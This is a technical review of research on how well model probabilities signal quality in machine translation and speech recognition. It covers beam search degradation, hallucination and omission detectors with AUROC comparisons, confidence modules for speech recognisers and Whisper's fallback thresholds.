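### Miscalibrated end markers

*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) traces the beam search curse to miscalibrated token probabilities. In its example, a model starts a translation with "It's" at probability 0.4 or "That's" at 0.6, when the right values would be 0.3 and 0.7. The best continuations are "ok" at 0.91 after "It's" and "awesome" at 0.6 after "That's". Greedy decoding returns the correct translation, "That's awesome", at 0.360, while a beam of 2 returns "It's ok", at 0.364. With the right values for the first word, "That's awesome" would have a probability of 0.42 and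 "It's ok" 0.27, so both searches would return the correct translation.

To measure calibration, Kumar and Sarawagi gave six trained models the correct beginning of each reference translation, so that a model's earlier mistakes could not affect the result. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. They calculated expected calibration error with bins 0.05 wide and weighted every token in the vocabulary by its probability, because beam search considers more than the top one. The errors ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. Five of the models were recurrent networks, an older design, and all were overconfident. The sixth was a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and was slightly underconfident.

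The end marker was much worse calibrated than other tokens. When one English–German recurrent model gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended only 60% of the time. Kumar and Sarawagi therefore fitted a correction that lowers the end marker's probability when the model's attention weights have covered little of the source sentence. It also rescales all token probabilities, based on how spread out the attention is and how probable each token already was. This correction can change which candidate scores highest, unlike a rescaling of finished scores.

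The table shows how much BLEU changed between the narrowest and the widest beam:

| Model | Beam widths | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, recurrent | 10 to 80 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| English–German, recurrent, 4 layers | 10 to 80 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| English–German, recurrent, 8 layers | 10 to 80 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| German–English, recurrent (GNMT) | 10 to 80 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| German–English, recurrent (NMT) | 10 to 80 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
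| English–German, Transformer | 4 to 12 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

The loss shrank in five of the six models. These results may be optimistic because they come from development data that also supplied some of the examples used to fit the correction.

The Transformer doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because it lost the most BLEU even though it gave the end marker too little probability rather than too much. One possible reason is that the calibration figures mainly reflect tokens with high probabilities. If the model gave the end marker a probability of 0.001 in the first position, where it should be close to zero, the figures would barely change, but an empty translation could still become the most probable one.

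### Copied sentences and improbable first tokens

Some bad translations are as long as good ones. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found that some very probable outputs were untranslated copies of the source sentence. The model learned to copy from its training data, where 1.1% to 2.0% of the supposed translations were largely copies of the source. Copies were more common in the model's output and increased as the beam widened, from 2.6% of outputs with greedy decoding to 2.9% with a beam of 5 and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

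The model gave the first word of a copy a very low probability, which matched how rare copies were in training. After about three copied tokens, it gave further copying a probability close to 1. For example, a 20-token copy that starts with one token at 0.01 and continues with 19 at 0.99 has a probability of 0.0083, while a correct translation with 20 tokens at 0.75 has a probability of 0.0032. A narrow beam would probably drop the copy at the first token, but a wide one could keep it long enough for it to outscore the translation. Length normalisation would not change the ranking because both outputs have 20 tokens.

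To test whether copies caused the drop in quality, Ott and colleagues replaced some translations in a clean dataset with copies of the source and trained models on the result. With 1% copies, BLEU at a beam width of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every width except 1. On the clean data without added copies, BLEU rose as the beam widened. On the original, noisier data, they removed much of the problem by filtering out poor training pairs and discarding any candidate that shared at least half its words with the source.

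Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found a more general version of this pattern. They studied beam search on three tasks (translation, image captioning and summarisation, according to *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019)). As the beam widened, more outputs had a very improbable token early on, followed by a run of probable ones. These outputs tended to score worse on quality than less probable outputs without this pattern.

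Cohen and Beck define a discrepancy as the log-probability of the best available token minus that of the chosen token. If the best first token has a probability of 0.5 and the search keeps one at 0.01, the discrepancy is 3.9. When they prevented beam search from making large discrepancies, wider beams no longer reduced quality. This explanation accounts for copies. It also fits empty translations, where the end marker is an improbable first token and no later tokens lower the score further.

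### Whether the most probable translation is representative

Models spread their probability over a very large number of translations. Ott and colleagues sampled 10,000 translations per sentence from their English–French model, choosing each token at random according to its probability. The samples covered only 24.9% of the total probability. Some of this spread was excessive. Two human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model averaged 28.6.

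Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable translation is a poor summary of what a model has learned. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. The samples included the beam search output for fewer than half of the English and German news sentences, and for only 5% to 8% of the Sinhala and Nepali test sentences, where training data were scarce. An empty translation appeared for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and then only about once in the 1,000 samples. The empty translation can therefore be the most probable one and still have a probability of only about 0.001.

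Eikema and Aziz call the most probable translation "essentially arbitrary". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that this translation is inadequate, but looks for what causes bad outputs.

As an alternative, Eikema and Aziz choose the sample that is most similar, on average, to all the others. An empty translation does badly under this rule because it resembles none of them. With 30 samples, the rule beat beam search for Sinhala and Nepali, scoring 26.0 against 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. For German it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 against 37.1. The rule seems to help most where the model is least certain.

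### How many sentences get worse

An average drop in quality can hide the fact that most translations do not change. He, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, compared beams of 5 and 100 sentence by sentence, using a large Transformer and 3,004 news sentences:

| Direction | Worse with a beam of 100 | Same BLEU | Better with a beam of 100 | BLEU for the whole test set |
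|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 530 | 1,968 | 506 | 28.9 to 27.4 |
| German–English | 513 | 1,976 | 515 | 33.8 to 33.2 |

With the wider beam, about one sentence in six got a worse translation, and about as many got a better one. The overall score still fell because of a small number of sentences for which the wider beam found a much more probable translation. The larger the gain in probability, the more BLEU tended to fall. When the gain was small, the new translation was about as likely to be better as worse.

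The split between worse and better translations was less even on text unlike the training data. In a test set of 1,267 medical sentences, 486 English–German translations got worse and 347 got better. For German–English, 346 got worse and 275 got better.

He and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 sentences from their own training data, after turning off the techniques that normally prevent memorisation. These models predicted about 95% of training tokens correctly, but exact search still gave worse translations than a beam of 5. In one example, the model's output differed from the human translation by one word, "of the countries concerned" instead of "in the countries concerned", yet the model assigned its own version about 90 times the probability. The human wording may be just as good, so even a very accurate model can give two equally acceptable translations very different scores.

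### Translation by large language models

*Salute the Classic* (2024), the most direct test of the beam search curse on a large language model, did not find it. The paper fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100,000 German–English sentence pairs and tested it with increasingly wide beams. Wider beams raised BLEU and barely changed COMET, a learned measure that depends more on meaning. The paper concludes that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models, but it tested only one model translating between two well-resourced languages.

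Newer work mostly uses narrow beams. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) finds that a beam of 5 gives better translations than random sampling, though more slowly. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and avoided wider beams because of the earlier findings. With NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, about half of 124 target languages benefited from a beam of 7. Features of the languages and their training data explained 53% of the variation in how much the wider beam raised probability, but only 9% of the variation in how much it raised quality. For Tower+, a large language model tuned for translation, Hirak and colleagues analysed the gains in probability but not in quality.

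Nobody appears to have tested beams of 100 or more on translation by a recent large language model, so their effect there remains an open question. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports losses in other uses of beam search. With ranking by perplexity, a beam of 4 did 5.4 points worse than a beam of 1 for a Llama model but made almost no difference for a Qwen model.

There is better evidence that large language models still rank candidate translations imperfectly. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) collected 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They then trained models to make the translations' log-probabilities correlate with these scores. For English–German, a 13-billion-parameter Tower model trained this way scored 94.2 on XCOMET, another learned quality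 measure, compared with 92.5 for the standard version. A model trained only on the best translations scored 92.7, so most of the gain came from improving the correlation.

### Detecting errors across sentences

All of these failures concern the choice between translations of the same sentence. Probability may still be informative when comparing different sentences, and some of the same studies suggest that it is. Ott and colleagues added up the probabilities of the 200 candidates in each beam and grouped the sentences by this total. The human translation was among the candidates more often when the total was higher, at close to the rate the model predicted. But the sentences with the highest totals were typically very short, so length may account for part of this result.

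Wu and colleagues found that after their training, the average log-probability of a translation also predicted human quality ratings better than some models built for that purpose. This suggests that learning to rank translations of the same sentence can also help with comparing translations of different sentences, at least when training targets the ranking directly.

Some of the worst outputs can pass a confidence threshold. In the example above, the copy has a geometric mean of 0.79 and the correct translation 0.75, so no cut-off on that score could flag the copy without also flagging the correct translation. A cut-off on the lowest token probability could separate them, because it is 0.01 for the copy and 0.75 for the correct translation. Checking how many words the output shares with the source would catch the copy more directly, and comparing the output's length with the source's would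 catch empty or badly shortened translations.

Widening the beam to raise scores would be a mistake, because the sentences whose probability rises most are the most likely to get worse. That rise could be a useful warning. He and colleagues propose identifying such sentences and using a narrow beam for them, but did not test a way to do this.

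## Machine translation: finding hallucinated translations

A hallucinated translation is partly or wholly unrelated to its source. In one example from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), the German source is about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view. The English output is "The staff were very friendly and helpful," which someone who reads only English would have no reason to doubt.

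Hallucinations are rare, so most earlier researchers provoked them, for example by corrupting the source sentences or the training data. Guerreiro and colleagues instead searched for hallucinations that a model produced from ordinary text, and tested whether low probability can be used to detect them.

### A test set of natural hallucinations

The model was a small Transformer that translated from German to English with a beam of 5. Guerreiro and colleagues trained it on two-thirds of a dataset of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for analysis. After removing badly matched pairs, they had about 1.3 million unseen sentences, too many to check by hand, so they ran ten detectors on the translations and took the 250 that each detector rated most suspicious. They added random samples from each detector's most suspicious 0.4%, and two professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415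 translations.

Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had less severe errors and 294 were hallucinations. The translators classed 118 of the hallucinations as "fully detached", like the sentence about the staff. Another 90 were "strongly detached", meaning they kept some link to the source. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there. The other 86 were "oscillatory", with wrongly repeated words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

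The translators agreed closely on which outputs were fully detached, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For strongly detached outputs, kappa was only 0.45, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes on this type may come from uncertain labels.

### Log-probability against purpose-built detectors

Several of the ten detectors each look for a single symptom of hallucination. One flags low-quality translations that repeat a four-word phrase more often than the source does. It raised no false alarms, but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another flags low-quality translations that the model also produced for other sources. Only ten of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations.

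Two more detectors use attention weights, which control how much the decoder draws on each source token. One checks whether the model put most of its attention on the marker that ends the source. Almost all the translations with this pattern were correct, although researchers had suspected that hallucinating models produce it. The other detector counts the source words that received little attention, and it worked much better.

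Length-normalised log-probability was the best detector that did not need a human reference translation, and it was about as good as COMET, which does need one. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that estimates quality without a reference, often failed to separate hallucinations from milder errors. Using it as a second filter would have discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability caught.

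Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, calculated AUROCs on the same data, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 |
| Source words with little attention | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.774 | 0.595 |
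| Unusual attention | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 |
| CometKiwi | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.930 |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.897 | 0.846 |

This second paper introduced the "unusual attention" detector, which measures how far a translation's attention pattern is from an even spread and from the patterns of good translations. CometKiwi is a newer quality estimator trained on more than a million human ratings. LaBSE compares the meanings of the source and the translation.

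Log-probability beat the older attention heuristic by 0.04 overall, mainly because it was better at detecting oscillatory hallucinations, though these were still the type it detected least well. Once a model has repeated a phrase, further repetitions probably become easy to predict, so the later tokens raise the average log-probability.

An AUROC of 0.834 still leaves many false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations would also flag 59% of the other translations, compared with 73% for the attention heuristic and 27% for LaBSE. Some of those flags would be useful, since a third of the other translations had errors.

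These rates will not hold in everyday use, because the test set contains only translations that at least one detector flagged. The correct ones may therefore be harder than usual to tell from hallucinations. But the test set also omits any hallucination that all ten detectors missed. Log-probability was one of the ten, so the set is bound to include hallucinations with very low probability.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins recommend setting the threshold at a low percentile of the scores on clean text similar to the training data. This needs no labels, and 10,000 sentences gave nearly the same threshold as the full 1.3 million. They also tried to repair 200 translations that were flagged by log-probability at the 0.4% threshold. For each one, they generated ten alternatives while randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and used COMET-QE to select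 the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. So the model could usually translate these sentences, and most hallucinations were due more to chance than to a gap in its knowledge.

### Comparing the output with the source

Log-probability only indirectly measures whether a translation depends on its source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured this more directly with ALTI+. A Transformer computes each output token from the source tokens and the output tokens it has already generated. ALTI+ splits each layer's computation into a sum with one term for each of these tokens, and estimates how much each term contributes to the result. For each output token, Dale and colleagues added up the contributions of the source tokens, then averaged these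 totals over the translation. A low average suggests that the model was mostly continuing its own text.

They also tested two detectors that use separate models. LaBSE turns sentences in different languages into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the source and translation vectors measures how similar their meanings are. It was trained to pick out the true translation of a sentence from a set of alternatives. The other detector, XNLI, estimates the probability that the source implies the translation and the probability that the translation implies the source, then multiplies them.

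The table gives results for the same German–English translations. The precision figures are for a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

| Detector | AUROC, all | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
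| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

For fully detached hallucinations, source contribution had more than twice the precision of log-probability. To find about 106 of the 118, a reviewer would have to read roughly 340 translations flagged by log-probability, but only 160 flagged by source contribution. The AUROCs, 0.935 for log-probability and 0.987 for source contribution, understate this difference because AUROC does not depend on how rare the errors are.

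When all hallucinations were considered together, source contribution had no such advantage. Dale and colleagues suggest that it is best at finding outputs in which most tokens are hallucinated because it is averaged over the whole translation. With either internal measure, some strongly detached hallucinations looked like fully detached ones, while others looked like ordinary errors.

LaBSE nearly doubled the precision of log-probability over all hallucinations, from 13.9% to 25.9%. But flagging every translation would already give a precision of 9.5%, since Dale and colleagues counted 9.5% of the translations in the test set as hallucinations. Sentence similarity is still used to check translation models. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), for example, looked for hallucinations by comparing the meanings of outputs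 with those of human translations.

### Results across 18 translation directions

All the results so far come from one model and one pair of languages. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested the detectors on 18 translation directions, using a 600-million-parameter version of the translation model NLLB-200 with a beam of 5. Ten directions paired English with widely used languages such as Arabic and Chinese, six paired it with Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba, and two were between Spanish and Yoruba. Professional translators marked hallucinations and omissions, and graded each by how many words it affected.

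The scores below are averages over the 18 directions. Each score is the share of pairs of translations with different severity grades that a detector ranks correctly, which extends AUROC to several grades.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions | Artificial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Use of each source token | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
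| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Unusual attention | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Log-probability was the most stable of these detectors across languages, and the advantage of source contribution disappeared. Most external models did well for widely used languages but much worse for the others, where XNLI was close to chance. They had probably been trained on too little text in those languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, a multilingual quality estimator, was the exception, matching the best detectors for widely used languages and beating them for the rest. A team working with a less common language would therefore need to check that an external detector works for that language, while log-probability comes from the translation model itself.

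The score for detecting hallucinations by unusual attention fell from 0.87 on the German–English data to 0.53, barely above chance. NLLB puts about 75% of its attention on the marker at the end of the source text, which may hide the pattern, although excluding the marker helped little.

The last column shows results for hallucinations that the researchers provoked by weakening the connection between the decoder and the source. Source contribution ranked first on these, ahead of log-probability, which had beaten it on natural hallucinations. A detector that does well on artificial errors may therefore not be the best at finding errors a model makes on its own.

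*HalOmi* has only 144 to 197 translations for each direction, and in some directions as few as 3% of them, or about five, contain hallucinations. The averages across directions are therefore more reliable than the results for any single direction, though they describe only one model.

### Omissions

An omission leaves out part of the source. Log-probability scored 0.56 at finding omissions in translations without hallucinations, little better than chance. It covers only the tokens the model wrote, so it has no term for what is missing. If a model translates the first of two sentences well and then stops, only the probability of the end marker can reveal a problem, and averaging it with the other tokens dilutes it.

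Two English–Spanish examples from *HalOmi* show that the score can be misleading. The model correctly translated the one-word source "Kemet" as "Kemet", with a log-probability of −2.76. Its translation of a passage about the discovery of a tomb left out the whole second sentence but scored higher, at −0.66. Any threshold that flagged the omission would also flag the correct translation.

The best detector, at 0.77, was a reversed version of source contribution, which measures how much the model used each source token. If many source tokens were hardly used, the translation has probably left something out. The ordinary version measures how much each output token depends on the source, which is a weak signal of omissions because the words present may all be well supported. The reversed version could also help detect the shortened translations that wide beams tend to find.

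### Synthetic errors in Sinhala–English translation

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, tested log-probability on English translations from Sinhala, a Sri Lankan language with relatively little training data. No set of labelled hallucinations existed for this language pair, so they made one by corrupting correct translations. They changed numbers, swapped names, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a model rewrite the sentence with high randomness. Many errors combined two of these methods.

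They trained a detector on about 10,500 examples, half of them corrupted. It takes the Sinhala source and the English translation as input and labels each English word as hallucinated or not. A sentence's score is the share of its English words flagged as hallucinated. On a test set of 3,017 sentences, the detector had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.882 for LaBSE and 0.880 for log-probability.

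Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then combined the three scores, choosing the weights on separate validation data. The best combination gave the trained detector a weight of 0.9, LaBSE 0.1 and log-probability zero, and raised the AUROC to 0.979. A combination that gave log-probability a weight of 0.2 reached 0.977. So log-probability was informative by itself, but did not improve detection once the trained detector was included.

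This comparison favours the trained detector, which was tested on the same kinds of corruption it was trained on. The detector did use the source, because giving it the wrong Sinhala sentence lowered its AUROC to 0.54. But a version trained without any Sinhala still reached 0.85, so the corrupted English must often have been odd on its own. Odd English would also lower the log-probability, which may explain part of the log-probability's AUROC of 0.880.

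The log-probabilities in this test also differ from ordinary beam-search scores, because a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model scored sentences supplied to it instead of its own translations. The same model had written the random rewrites behind about a third of the corrupted sentences, but from the correct English and without beam search. Beam search selects for high probability, so its hallucinations are likely to score better than random rewrites or inserted errors. However, the researchers added up the token log-probabilities without dividing by length, which penalises long correct sentences, so a length-normalised score might have done better. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins would count a wrong name as a translation error and not as a hallucination, so the two studies partly measure different things.

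Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also translated 1,485 Sinhala sentences with eight systems, using a beam of 4. The table shows how often the detector flagged at least one word, and how many of the flagged translations were among the system's lowest-scoring 30% by log-probability. The last column is the rank correlation between log-probability and the share of flagged words, where −1 would mean that translations with lower log-probability always had a larger share of flagged words.

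| System | Flagged translations | Flagged translations in the lowest 30% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 51 | 55% | −0.10 |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion | 70 | 59% | −0.13 |
| mBART-50, many-to-one | 93 | 57% | −0.18 |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 129 | 59% | −0.22 |
| mBART-50, many-to-many | 140 | 62% | −0.25 |
| M2M-100, 418 million | 253 | 60% | −0.30 |
| mT5 | 329 | 67% | −0.44 |
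| OPUS-MT | 433 | 55% | −0.37 |

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that when a strong system such as NLLB makes an error that the detector finds, the system is largely confident in it. The table supports a weaker claim. The detector flagged only 51 of NLLB's translations and the other 1,434 are tied at zero, so even perfect agreement would give a correlation of about −0.32, compared with about −0.73 for mT5. More than half of the flagged NLLB translations were also in the lowest-scoring 30%, a share similar to that of most other systems. This overlap may partly reflect length, since a longer sentence has a lower total log-probability and more words for the detector to flag.

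Nobody labelled these translations by hand, so the flags are not confirmed errors. The detector tends to flag harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", and English subjects that colloquial Sinhala leaves out.

*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) provides some older evidence from real Sinhala–English output. Professional translators rated the quality of translations in six language pairs. On 1,000 Sinhala–English sentences, the correlation between their ratings and length-normalised log-probability was 0.40. The correlations for the other pairs ranged from 0.21 for English–German, where nearly all translations were good, to 0.65 for Romanian–English. The ratings measure general quality, so these correlations do not show how well log-probability identifies hallucinations.

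### Confident translations that ignore the source

A decoder that makes little use of the source can still write probable English, because the earlier words are often enough to predict the next one. After "The staff were very friendly and", the word "helpful" is likely whatever the German source sentence was about. Log-probability then mostly measures how predictable the English is, rather than whether it translates the source.

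Like a copied sentence, a hallucination can therefore score higher than a correct translation with unusual words, even if its first token is improbable.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested a model's probability score on text unlike its training data. People labelled 423 German–English translations of European Union legal texts and 408 English–Chinese translations of TED talks. The score detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.50 on the talks, which is chance level, and 0.38 on the legal texts, where hallucinations tended to score higher than other translations. The model gave high scores to some hallucinations made up of common words and low scores to some faithful translations with rare words.

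This is much worse than the AUROC of 0.83 on Guerreiro and colleagues' German–English data. One likely reason is the change of subject matter. Another is that Xu and colleagues mostly chose translations with low scores on BLEU, COMET or a measure of sentence similarity. They did not select for low probability, so confident hallucinations were more likely to enter the test set.

Fomicheva and colleagues also found that log-probability barely changes on unfamiliar text. In Estonian–English translation, it averaged −0.440 on text like the training data and −0.445 on the least similar sentences from Wikipedia. With Monte Carlo dropout, the average fell from −0.592 to −0.685, a clearer sign that the text was unfamiliar. They also describe two translations with almost the same log-probability, −0.50 and −0.48, that people rated 62 and 1 out of 100. In the worse one, very high probabilities for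 common function words offset, in the average, low probabilities for the words that carried the meaning.

One way to separate good English from good translation is to compare the probability of each token with and without the source:

$$\log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) - \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \varnothing)$$

Here ∅ is an empty source. If a token is equally likely with or without the source, the difference is zero, however probable the token is. *HalOmi* used this score to find individual hallucinated words, and for widely used languages it worked better than ordinary log-probability. Source contribution worked better still, and combining it with log-probability improved results further.

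A model may still use the source when it produces some hallucinations. When Xu and colleagues provoked hallucinations by misspelling words or inserting a random token, the source contributed slightly more overall than in normal translations. But the model relied on a small part of the source, often its beginning, and kept relying on the same part as it wrote. A small classifier that used these patterns had an AUROC of 0.91 on the legal texts and 0.96 on the talks.

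A similar approach works when the source is not text. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) reports that in sign language translation, a measure of how much the model relied on the video detected hallucinations better than confidence, perplexity or entropy. Combining it with those scores worked best overall, so token probabilities were still useful alongside a direct check on the source.

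## Speech recognition: confidence scores for transcripts

Speech recognition is a cleaner test of confidence scores than translation, because a recording usually has only one correct transcript, while a sentence can have many good translations. A program can therefore compare the output with a human transcript and mark each word right or wrong. Suppose a speaker says "send the final report to me today" and the recogniser writes "lend the report to me me today". The program finds the fewest edits that turn the first sentence into the second. "Lend" is a substitution, the second "me" is an insertion and the missing "final" is a deletion. The word error rate (WER) is the number of edits divided by the number of words spoken, which here is 3/7, or 43%.

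A confidence score could flag "lend" and the extra "me", but not the missing "final", because the model produced no token for it. Catching omissions requires a different check, as it does in translation. The error labels also depend on first standardizing the text, so that differences such as "you're" versus "you are", or "$68 million" versus the same amount in words, don't count as errors.

### Word probabilities in older and newer recognisers

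Older recognisers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that produce the sound. They stored the likely transcripts as a lattice, a graph in which every path is one possible transcript. A word's confidence was the total probability of the paths through it, divided by the total for all paths. Suppose the lattice has three paths:

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| the sky is clear | 0.5 |
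| the sky was clear | 0.2 |
| this guy is clear | 0.3 |

The word "sky" gets 0.7, "guy" gets 0.3, and "clear" gets 1.

Newer recognisers work like the translation models in the earlier sections, with an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes tokens. Each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so paths that differ in one early word can't merge later. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, note that this makes lattice-style word probabilities impractical because they take too much computation. The obvious substitute is the decoder's probability for each token, but this assumes the earlier tokens are correct. In the example, once the decoder has written "this", the probability of "guy" is 1, although the lattice gives it only 0.3.

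Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, found that these probabilities also leave beam search with little to choose from. Training rewards a model for putting all its probability on the correct token, so plausible alternatives, such as words that sound the same, get almost none. When Chorowski and Jaitly flattened a trained model's probabilities without changing their order, greedy decoding gave the same transcripts as before, but beam search found better ones, provided that it could not stop too early.

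They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability slightly below 1, such as 0.95. With a beam of 10, this lowered the WER on read newspaper sentences from 14.2% to 10.6%.

Like the translation models, the recogniser tended to give short outputs higher scores. For one recording, the correct transcript had a log-probability of −34.5, a version without most of the first clause had −19.9, and an empty transcript had −12.5. Dividing each log-probability by the number of characters puts the correct transcript (about −0.36) well above the empty one, but still below the shortened one (about −0.30).

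### Filtering transcripts by confidence

Li and colleagues tested whether developers could use confidence scores to find accurate transcripts for extra training data. They trained a hidden Markov system and an attention-based model on the same 100 hours of audiobooks. Both had a word error rate of 7% to 8% on a test set of clear speech. The researchers then kept only the transcripts above a confidence threshold and measured their word error rate.

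The WER fell steadily as the threshold rose for the hidden Markov system, but it spiked at high thresholds for the attention-based model, so some of that model's highest-scoring transcripts were badly wrong. Few transcripts remain at such thresholds, so a handful of high-scoring failures may be enough to cause the spike. Still, a developer who kept only the highest-scoring transcripts for training would include those failures in the training data.

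A summary measure can hide this problem. On clear speech, the model's token probabilities had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.976, where 1 is perfect. This area is the share of accepted tokens that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. A random ranking would score roughly 0.93, because most tokens are correct.

Li and colleagues also measured calibration with normalised cross-entropy (NCE):

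$$\text{NCE} = \frac{H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{score}}}{H_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *H* is the average penalty for the probabilities given to correct and wrong tokens, with especially large penalties for confident mistakes. The baseline gives every token the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct tokens. Perfect scores have an NCE of 1, and scores less informative than the baseline have an NCE below 0.

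The model's training used five techniques to reduce overfitting. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, and the table shows three of the results. The first figure in each cell is for clear speech and the second is for more difficult speech.

| Training | WER | Precision-recall area | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five techniques | 7.5% / 21.6% | 0.976 / 0.912 | −0.195 / 0.131 |
| Without label smoothing | 10.6% / 24.6% | 0.985 / 0.950 | 0.106 / −0.131 |
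| Without noise in the weights | 12.9% / 25.8% | 0.978 / 0.925 | −0.459 / −0.012 |
| Without masking parts of the audio | 10.8% / 34.3% | 0.952 / 0.911 | 0.012 / 0.160 |

Removing label smoothing worsened the transcripts but improved the ranking of tokens. A team that chooses its training methods by WER alone could therefore end up with less useful confidence scores.

The NCE on clear speech may be negative partly because the model is underconfident. Label smoothing trained it to give the correct token a probability of about 0.8, but about 93% of its tokens were correct. At that accuracy, giving every token a score of 0.8 would produce an NCE of about −0.26. The model could give very high scores to some wrong tokens even if it is underconfident on average.

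### An added confidence module

To get better scores without changing the recogniser, Li and colleagues added a small network that estimates the chance that each token is correct. Its inputs are the decoder's internal state, the token just generated and a summary of the audio the decoder is attending to. The network has one hidden layer and adds only 0.4% more parameters.

For training, the recogniser transcribed each recording with beam search and returned eight candidates. A program aligned them with the human transcript and labelled each token 1 if correct and 0 if it was a substitution or insertion. The researchers also masked more of the audio than usual to train the module on more errors.

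The module raised the area under the precision-recall curve for tokens from 0.976 to 0.990 on clear speech and from 0.912 to 0.958 on difficult speech. It also removed the spikes at high thresholds. Its raw probabilities were less well calibrated on difficult speech, where NCE fell from 0.131 to 0.019. After recalibration on separate data, the module's NCE was higher on both test sets, at 0.344 against 0.166 on clear speech and 0.275 against 0.172 on difficult speech.

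When Li and colleagues added a separate language model to the search, the transcripts became more accurate but the recogniser's word probabilities became worse confidence scores. The word error rate (WER) on clear speech fell from 7.5% to 6.8%, while the normalised cross-entropy (NCE) of the word probabilities fell from 0.269 to 0.103. The confidence module's NCE barely changed, from 0.350 to 0.337.

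### Whisper's fallback rule

Whisper, an open-source speech recogniser (OpenAI, 2022), uses confidence scores during transcription. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts collected from the internet.

Whisper transcribes long recordings in windows of up to 30 seconds. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the Whisper paper, describes a first attempt with a beam of 5, followed by two checks:

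- The length-normalised log-probability must be at least −1, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.37 per token.
- The text must not be too repetitive. Whisper compresses it and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repeated phrases compress well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests that the model is stuck in a loop.

If either check fails, Whisper tries again at a temperature of 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. At these temperatures it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of using beam search, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. In OpenAI's original code, if every attempt fails, Whisper keeps the text from the last one, even if an earlier attempt had a higher score.

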